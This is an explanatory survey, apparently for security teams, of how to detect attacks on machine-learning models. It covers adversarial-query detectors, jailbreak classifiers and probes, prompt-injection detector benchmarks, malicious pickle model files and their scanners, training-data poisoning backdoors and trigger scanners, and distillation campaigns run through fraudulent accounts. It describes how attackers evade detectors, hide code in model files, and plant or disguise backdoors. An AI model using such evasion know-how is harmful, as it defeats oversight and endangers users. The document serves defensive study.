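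Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tried to detect evasion attacks. They trained a neural network to turn each image into 256 numbers that are nearly the same for a photograph and a slightly rotated or brightened copy of it. For each new query, their detector finds the 50 most similar queries from the same account and calculates the mean distance to them. A small mean suggests that someone is making tiny changes to one picture. The researchers set the threshold for this mean so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if a user sent them in random order.

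In one experiment, researchers ran two known attacks on a model that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. One attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both attacks always succeeded because the experiment let them continue after each detection. In real use, the service would close the account after each detection, so an attacker would lose 288 accounts even with the quicker attack. The protection therefore depends on how expensive or difficult it is to open new accounts, for instance whether each one needs a new payment card.

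Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries. This is almost the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for its calculation and clears an account's history after each alarm. The false-positive rate is less convincing, because real users don't send photographs in random order, and someone who uploads 60 photographs of the same birthday cake might be flagged as an attacker.

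Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers could obtain as many accounts as they wanted. Their detector compares each image with everything the service has received since the last reset, perhaps a day earlier, whoever sent it. Comparing one large image with a million others pixel by pixel took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight uses short fingerprints:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes.
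2. It lays the values out in a line and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs.
3. It hashes each run together with a secret random value.
4. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
5. It flags the image if more than 25 of the 50 match a single earlier fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on models for four image collections. It detected every attempt, usually within seven queries, although detecting one type of attack took 19 to 48 on average. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless test images. When the service rejected every flagged image, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

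They also ran the detector from Chen and colleagues on the same photographs. It flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, while Blacklight flagged 69% to 99.6%, depending on the attack. Most of this gap arises because the detector from Chen and colleagues clears its history after each alarm, which limits it to about one alarm per 51 queries, or 2%. A single alarm is enough if closing an account stops the attacker, but when the attacker could continue from another account, 78% to 100% of attempts succeeded.

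Blacklight's low false-positive rate may not carry over to a public service. Research collections contain few copies of the same picture, but thousands of people may upload the same logo or joke in one day, and identical images match on all 50 hashes. A service could exempt exact copies, but slightly cropped or compressed ones would still cause false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rates of such detectors and showed how they trade off against false positives, which limits what tuning can achieve.

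Attackers who adapt to a known detector do much better than fixed test sets suggest. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found this for four query-sequence detectors, including Blacklight and the one from Chen and colleagues. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer detector that the same adaptive attack beat only by adding so much noise that the images were of little use. The detector's designers ran that test themselves, and an attack written specifically for their detector might do better.

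All of these detectors were designed for images, where similarity is easy to measure. Language-model providers have had to build other tools, such as Anthropic's classifier for distillation attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier can also judge the text itself. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the questions in a field. They reasoned that someone without training would need many reliable answers to make a chemical weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

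The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for each entry. Software then creates variations by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains its classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, its staff can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

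One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can't retract what the user has already read, so the training gives most weight to the highest estimate so far.

The best-known test results come from two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a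 product.

One reported attack seemed to succeed at first. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through to the user. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and refused far fewer requests, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks that it had not seen in training. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations in the sample, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. These are good results, but nobody had spent thousands of hours trying to break this version. The researchers also replayed some of the human testers' prompts against an improved system. It blocked more of them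 than the prototype had, but the testers had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

An error rate that is acceptable for a filter can be far too high for alerts. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question in a few seconds, but an alert takes up an analyst's time. If a service with a million conversations a day sent every extra refusal to its SOC, a rate of 0.38% would produce 3,800 alerts a day.

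### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the simplest way to use them, taking as its example an imaginary model with only three neurons. A researcher averages the model's activations over various texts about cats and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). If later activations point in the same direction, the model is probably dealing with cats again.

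A linear probe applies this idea to full-sized models. It multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Astral Codex Ten calls this "the dumbest possible technique", but adds that more ambitious attempts to map a model's concepts have generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

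The successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a probe trained to recognise harmful exchanges from activations in every layer of the model. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not be enough to stop an answer. The probe adds very little computation because the model already produces the activations. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

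In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

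That is well below 0.38%, but the improvement is smaller when the new system is compared with a version of the older design that the researchers rebuilt with newer training, which refused only 0.073% of traffic. The reduction in computing power is clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% as much as the rebuilt one.

Its resistance to attack is harder to judge. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability, and no jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. They had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but one discovery is too few to be sure. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate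 version without a probe, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

The probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, combining them worked much better than combining two text classifiers. This could help with detectors that repeatedly flag the same harmless user, because a second detector helps more when its errors are less closely related to those of the first. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers, so users such as chemistry teachers might still be wrongly flagged.

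A company can read a model's activations only if it runs the model itself. A company that uses a model through a cloud provider's API has to rely on whatever detection results the provider shares. Companies that run their own models will still need to retrain a probe for each new model, because the probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

### Prompt-injection detectors and harmless text

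A company that rents its model can still put a prompt-injection detector in front of it. Several are free to download. The most informative recent comparison is the benchmark from Shire and Kim, who tested four detectors with the settings a customer would get by default:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |
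| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 37% | 15% |

The lookalikes are the 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The last two products screen for a wider range of harmful prompts. They raised fewer false alarms than the specialised detectors but missed more than half of the injections.

Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own. The best had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. F1 combines precision *P* and the detection rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), with a maximum of 1. However, 53% of the test prompts were attacks. The same detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, so at the earlier example's rate of 20 attacks in a million requests, its precision would be at most 0.16%.

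It did worse on the harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar subjects that the researchers took from public collections. It flagged 31% of these, and the other two detectors flagged 46%. With thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rates the three could reach on these prompts were 23%, 24% and 28%.

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on lookalikes that the researchers had written themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from the public collections remained. A vendor that writes both its training and test examples could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed the problem. The researchers did not test whether training on prompts from the same public collections would help more.

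Some of the false alarms came from subject matter and format. One detector flagged a quarter of the passages from European human-rights cases. A simple keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless lookalikes, which suggests that security vocabulary causes some of the false alarms. The researchers also put lookalikes into formats that agents routinely read, by presenting them as a tool's output, burying them in longer text or giving them an official-sounding opening. Their own detectors flagged about 80% of these, and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them.

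Detection rates also vary with the test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors on 105,000 samples, including many indirect injections, which reach the model through a document or email. A ProtectAI detector, apparently the same model, caught only 8% of the indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. A Deepset detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text. A company that wants to protect an agent should therefore judge a detector by how well it catches indirect injections, not by its score on prompts that people type into a chatbot.

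*When Benchmarks Lie* also compares a probe on a model's activations with a language model that judges each prompt according to written instructions. When both were set to flag 3.5% of harmless text, the probe caught 68% of indirect injections and the judge caught 46%. Across four versions of its instructions, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The version that caught 93% asked the judge to act as a security analyst, and with it the judge also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection.

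Some classifiers raise no false alarms, at least on easier tests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. The paper's own safety classifier, LLaDA-Guard, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of them. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. These are general safety classifiers, so avoiding false alarms on NotInject doesn't mean that they would catch an injection. A model also wrote the prompts around chosen words, and Shire and Kim point out that the results may therefore understate false alarms on natural prompts.

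### What a SOC can take from each detector

To investigate an alarm, an analyst needs to know how strong the evidence is, why the detector fired, who sent the request and when it arrived.

| Detector | Score | Reason an analyst can check | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | *W* for one client's queries | A chart of the distances | The client |
| Chen and colleagues | Mean distance to the 50 nearest queries | The similar earlier queries, if a log kept them | The account |
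| Blacklight | Number of matching hashes | The earlier image that matched, if a log kept it | None, but a match can link two accounts |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Probability of harm after each token | The point where the answer stopped | From the application's records |
| Linear probe | Probability of harm after each token | The point where the score rose | From the application's records |
| Prompt-injection detector | Usually a probability for one piece of text | Only the text itself | From the application's records |

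All of the detectors can record when they raised an alarm, but this may be later than the start of the attack. PRADA needs more than 100 distances before it can raise an alarm, and the detector from Chen and colleagues needs 50 earlier queries, so the analyst has to search backwards for the start. The classifiers and the probe can raise an alarm during the first request.

Blacklight's matching of nearly identical images is especially useful when an attacker spreads queries over many accounts. If 40 new accounts keep sending versions of the same photograph, the matches connect them, even though no account has sent enough queries to look suspicious. The analyst can then compare their payment cards and network addresses. But Blacklight stores only hashes, which nobody can turn back into pictures, so the analyst can't see the matching images without an invocation log that includes them.

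Shire and Kim tested text detectors that receive one piece of text, return a verdict and store nothing between inputs. In the earlier example of the supplier's web page, such a detector might give the page a score of 0.97. That score is of little use until the application records it with the trace ID, the name of the tool that fetched the page and the employee's account. The analyst can then see that the suspicious text came from outside the company and that the agent uploaded a file seven seconds later.

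The application should also keep scores that were too low to trigger a block. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for testing separately whether a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts and whether its blocking decisions are good enough at a low false-positive rate. A detector with too many false positives to block prompts might still rank them well enough for a SOC to combine a middling score with other evidence, such as an unfamiliar upload address.

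A score is also meaningful only for the version of the detector that produced it. When Shire and Kim trained their best detector five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, it performed about equally well each time, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A SIEM rule that fires above 0.9 could therefore stop working after a routine update. The log should record the detector's version with each score, and the SOC has to set the threshold again whenever the version changes.

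## Laboratory tests on model files and training data

Detectors for prompts and queries work only once people are using a model. By then an attacker may already have hidden program code in the model's file or planted examples in its training data. Both can arrive in the same download, but they need different detectors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that hidden code runs on the computer that loads the model, so malware scanning is the first line of defence. A backdoor involves no malicious code because it is a learned response to a trigger.

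### How loading a model can run a program

A program that loads a saved model often has to rebuild layers and other objects as well as read the weights. Python's pickle format stores a list of instructions for doing this. One of them, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments from the file and calls the function. Normally this builds part of the model, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs a command on the computer. The command runs with the user's permissions as soon as the user loads the file.

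Formats that store only weights, such as SafeTensors, avoid this problem, but others are less safe than they look. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Keras, a popular machine-learning framework, that let a file run code even with the framework's safe mode on. Attackers can also use a framework's own operations for reading files and sending data. Such an attack may do nothing until the model receives an input, so a check that only loads the file can miss it.

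### Why file scanners disagree

Most scanners read a model file without running it. According to *Models Are Codes* (2024), they mainly look for unsafe libraries and function calls. Each scanner's designers have to decide which functions to forbid, but some functions are both useful to attackers and common in harmless models. For example, forbidding getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, causes false alarms, but allowing it lets attackers use it.

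No list can cover every way of running a command. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) inserted malicious code into harmless models to test their own detector, DynaHug, and several others. Two widely used scanners, PickleScan and ModelScan, each caught all 1,000 files with code copied from known malicious models. They caught only 44 of the 1,000 files that ran commands through less familiar Python packages.

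Scanners also differ in which files they can open. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) hid a malicious pickle inside five kinds of compressed file that machine-learning software loads normally. The scanners PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit missed all five. General antivirus software may also miss malicious models. When Nambiar and colleagues uploaded five known malicious models to VirusTotal, none of its 64 scanners flagged any.

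The same scanner can give very different results in different laboratories. Nambiar and colleagues found that the scanner Fickling flagged every file, malicious or not. Digregorio and colleagues tested it on another collection, where it caught every malicious file and flagged 38% of the harmless ones. Ali and Case used nearly the same collection as Digregorio and colleagues, but Fickling caught only 2 of 84 malicious files and flagged all 252 harmless ones. These last two teams used different versions of Fickling, and probably different modes. A company that reads "scanned with Fickling" on a model's page therefore learns little unless it also knows the version and settings. JFrog acknowledges in *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for its commercial scanner, that JFrog and the model-sharing site Hugging Face can each flag models that the other does not.

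### Recording what a model does to its computer

Ali and Case's own tool, MODELSHIELD, runs the model in isolation and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies the file's format, from 36 that it supports, and prepares an artificial input such as a random image.
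2. It puts a wrapper around the functions that load and run models. Each time a program calls one of them, the wrapper assigns an ID to the operation and records whether it is loading or inference.
3. A monitor inside the Linux kernel attaches this ID to every system call the operation makes. It also passes the ID on to any program or thread that the operation starts.
4. A classifier compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

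The IDs matter because loading a harmless model can produce thousands of system calls, some of which look suspicious on their own. Ali and Case cite an earlier study that looked for suspicious calls without this context, and 84% of the models it flagged were false positives.

Most patterns describe several steps. One pattern for stealing credentials matches only if the model opens a private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. Some patterns also require the number of bytes sent to be consistent with the number read. A 2,600-byte key becomes about 3,470 bytes in Base64, a common text encoding, so an upload of roughly that size meets the requirement but a 50 MB transfer does not.

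The largest group, with 83 patterns, covers the theft of sensitive information. The other seven groups include ransomware, cryptocurrency mining and remote control. Ali and Case mapped all eight groups to ATT&CK techniques, so a SOC could file the resulting alerts alongside its existing ones.

The comparison of MODELSHIELD with other tools used a public collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from the designers of PickleBall, a tool that restricts each file to the functions its software library needs. The times below come from a separate, larger scan.

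| Tool | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 2.3 s |
| PickleScan | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 | 0.07 s |
| ModelAudit | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 | 2.5 s |
| Fickling | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 | 0.06 s |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Not given |
| DynaHug | 84 of 84 | 252 of 252 | 3.5 s |
| MODELSHIELD | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | 12.3 s |

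MODELSHIELD raised no false alarms but caught only 56% of the malicious files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Five needed software missing from the test machine, and MODELSHIELD caught all five after the researchers installed that software. Four targeted Windows, four failed before doing anything, and one was mislabeled and contained no attack.

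Ali and Case argue that none of these were classification errors, because MODELSHIELD flagged every harmful sequence it observed. That is a fair defence of the classifier, but a SOC would still have approved all 37 files. The Windows attacks would have been dangerous on an employee's Windows laptop. A file that prints a message when loaded does no damage, but a SOC might want to know that someone was testing whether their code would run.

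MODELSHIELD did better against disguised attacks, catching all 29 published variants that the researchers tried, while no static scanner caught more than 19. But the hidden code in 25 of the variants read a private key, so the test shows that MODELSHIELD copes with new ways of delivering an attack but is weaker evidence that it copes with new kinds of harm. The researchers also had a language model review the system calls of 10,000 files that MODELSHIELD had passed. The language model found one malicious file whose behaviour matched none of the existing patterns, and the researchers added a pattern for it, much as a SOC adds a signature after an incident.

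### Scanning a public site

Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Many had names such as "pickle-scanner-bypass" and were probably researchers' experiments, but Ali and Case classed two as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but its main file was only 10 KB. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

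ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 files and ModelAudit caught 93%. MODELSHIELD's score of 100% is meaningless because the test set consisted of files it had already found. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, but only 8 of these were malicious, a precision of 1.4%. MODELSHIELD caught five of those eight.

Its own false-positive rate is uncertain. When a test of *n* harmless files produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 1.2% for 252 files. Roughly one file in 2,500 on Hugging Face is malicious, so a false-positive rate of 1.2% there would mean about 30 false alarms for each malicious file.

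A full scan takes 17.8 seconds on average, so one copy of MODELSHIELD can check about 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face would need many copies, but a company that downloads 20 models a week would need about six minutes of computing time a week.

### Baselines for loading a model

DynaHug also records system calls, but it learns a baseline instead of using a list of attacks. It counts how often harmless models make each call as they load, then flags models with unusual counts. Nambiar and colleagues trained a separate version for each type of task. The version for text generation caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious files and raised one false alarm on 2,025 harmless ones. However, the researchers had made all but 25 of the malicious files by inserting an attack into a harmless model. The version for text classification raised 28 false alarms on 2,004 files.

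In Ali and Case's test, DynaHug flagged every file, harmless or not. They used the version trained on text-generation models, but their collection also included models for other tasks and software libraries. Nambiar and colleagues also warn that recordings of system calls vary with the machine and its software. The two results are therefore compatible. DynaHug can work well on models like those in its training data, but a SOC would have to build a baseline for each task on its own machines.

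Digregorio and colleagues built a simpler baseline. Their tool, RE-MOAT, has a list of permitted actions for each combination of framework and phase, such as loading a PyTorch model, and flags anything else. The lists are short, with 27 different entries in total, because models that use the same framework load in much the same way. An anomaly detector can work here because its task is narrow, and Sommer and Paxson recommended narrow tasks for anomaly detectors on networks.

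RE-MOAT flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. This is much stronger evidence of a low false-positive rate than a test on 252 files, since it puts the rate below about 1 in 26,000. But they inspected only the flagged files, so the scan doesn't show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. They also tested only the loading of files, and they left out 10,815 files, mainly because these needed extra software.

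On nearly the same collection that Ali and Case used, RE-MOAT caught 74% of the malicious files, or 100% if 21 files that only print messages or fail to run an attack are counted as harmless. A buyer comparing two vendors' detection rates should therefore ask how each vendor counted such files.

Digregorio and colleagues describe their method as a form of host-based intrusion detection, which SOCs have long used. Security software on laptops and servers already records when one program starts another or connects to an unfamiliar address. MODELSHIELD also links these events to the model file that caused them. A SOC could run such a tool before a model enters the company's registry, then keep monitoring the machines that use the model in case it contains hidden code that runs only on a particular date or after a particular input.

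### Two hundred and fifty documents

Host monitoring doesn't help when an attacker poisons the training data from outside. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to try to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

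The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models still wrote normally. In further experiments, the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

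The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is one token in about 620,000. If 250 documents were also enough for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which the study did not test, the share would be one token in 24 million.

An alarm based on volume would miss this, because the poison amounts to less than 2 MB of text. Drift tests would miss it too, just as they miss rare attacks on a busy service. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains 260 million documents, so the 250 poisoned ones can change any measured share by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

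A filter that scores each document separately would do better here, since random tokens have very high perplexity. But an attacker who wanted a different behaviour could write the poisoned documents in fluent English.

The study also does not show how dangerous such a backdoor would be in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. Writing gibberish is a fairly simple behaviour, and planting more complex ones might require more examples.

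### What a company can check in its data

If an intruder changes stored training data, the training logs may show who did it. For data from outside, a company also has to check where each record came from. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes how an attacker can take over an expired domain on such a list and put poisoned content at an address people already trust. A company can look for domains that have changed owner since the list was made and leave out their pages.

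Hashes can catch the same trick if the dataset's publisher stored one for each page, because a page that has changed will no longer match. Ordinary pages change too, so the company would have to discard some harmless data. A hash also can't reveal poison that was already there when the publisher calculated it, which matters for sites that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of one common training corpus, about 1,700 times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

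A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key approved a file with a particular hash. Checking it can reveal that somebody altered a copy after the publisher signed it, but not whether the publisher's data was clean. An attacker can also validly sign a malicious model with their own key, so signatures are most useful when a company keeps a short list of publishers it trusts.

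Engineers can also test how the finished model behaves. If they suspect that a phrase is a trigger, they can add it to a few hundred ordinary prompts and compare the answers with and without it. But they can't find an unknown trigger by trying every phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

A scanner from Microsoft narrows this search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has the model's weights but doesn't know the trigger or what it does, and that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. Their scanner relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples.

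The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text with 510 different settings. Some of this text nearly copies poisoned examples. The scanner collects recurring phrases from the text and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger usually changes the answers, makes them more predictable, and draws little of the model's attention from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't always need the complete phrase. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

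As summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. For a backdoor that made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. These detection rates are promising, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. A rate that high would make the scanner impractical for a public site where most models are clean.

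The assumptions also limit what it can find. Souly and colleagues planted their main backdoor during the first stage of training, not in fine-tuning, and a model may memorise those examples less strongly. A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. To test whether poisoned examples leak out, the researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity, already knowing the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

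Attackers can also adapt to a scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that finds part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. When an attacker left the weights that the method examines out of the backdoor training and then disguised them, the method failed on all 16 models. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models disguised with random noise. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing, which may make future scanners easier to compare. The benchmark assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, so its results won't be directly comparable with those of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

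### Which attacks leave traces on a host

Malicious code in a model file leaves traces on the host when it runs, because it has to use the operating system to steal a file or contact the attacker. Until then, the only evidence is in the file. Data poisoning leaves such traces only if the attacker broke in to plant the examples, and those traces are only on the machines of the company that trained the model. Someone who downloads the finished model usually has neither the company's logs nor the dataset, and can examine only the weights and the model's behaviour.

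This distinction is partly blurred for agents. If a trigger causes a backdoored coding agent to upload a password file, the host records the file access and the network connection, just as it would for a malicious model file. An analyst might then spend days looking for malware that doesn't exist. Reinstalling the server would not fix the problem, because reloading the same weights would restore the backdoor.

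## Attacks observed at scale: copied models and planted instructions

Unlike lab researchers, a company that runs a popular model doesn't know in advance which requests are attacks, so it can report only the ones it finds. The largest attacks that providers have reported so far are distillation attacks.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had produced more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies could not have opened accounts in their own names.

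| Company | Exchanges | What it tried to copy | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, tactful replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
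| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its prompts show what distillers value. In some, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. A model trained on such text can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. In other prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and those grades are useful for reinforcement learning.

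Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic claims high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases on partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. The attributions also depended partly on the distillers' carelessness, because no one can trace requests to a named researcher if the distiller has removed all identifying details from them.

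According to The Hacker News (2026), Google's threat-intelligence group found and disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models with more than 100,000 prompts. That is close to the size of the DeepSeek campaign and less than 1% of the size of MiniMax's.

### Why limits on single accounts fail

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 of the 16 million exchanges each. If the campaigns had lasted a month, that would be 22 exchanges a day per account. Someone who uses Claude to write software can easily send more than that in an afternoon, because a coding agent calls the model again after each step.

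The number of exchanges per account varied widely around that average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If it had 500 accounts, for example, each would have sent 6,800 exchanges on average. A limit per account might have caught those. But Moonshot also used several types of account, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

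Later campaigns differed even more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station WDEZ. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the report's figures for a ten-day operation by Moonshot.

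| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | At most about 860 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 in total, or 6 a day |

A provider that investigated every account exceeding 500 exchanges a day would probably flag many of Alibaba's accounts on the busiest day, along with many hard-working programmers. It would miss the average Moonshot account, because the limit is almost 100 times that account's daily volume. Lowering the limit to five a day would flag that account, but also most of the provider's legitimate customers.

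Banning accounts one at a time doesn't help much. Distillers buy access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any account they lose. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so even an analyst who read an account's whole history might have found mostly ordinary questions.

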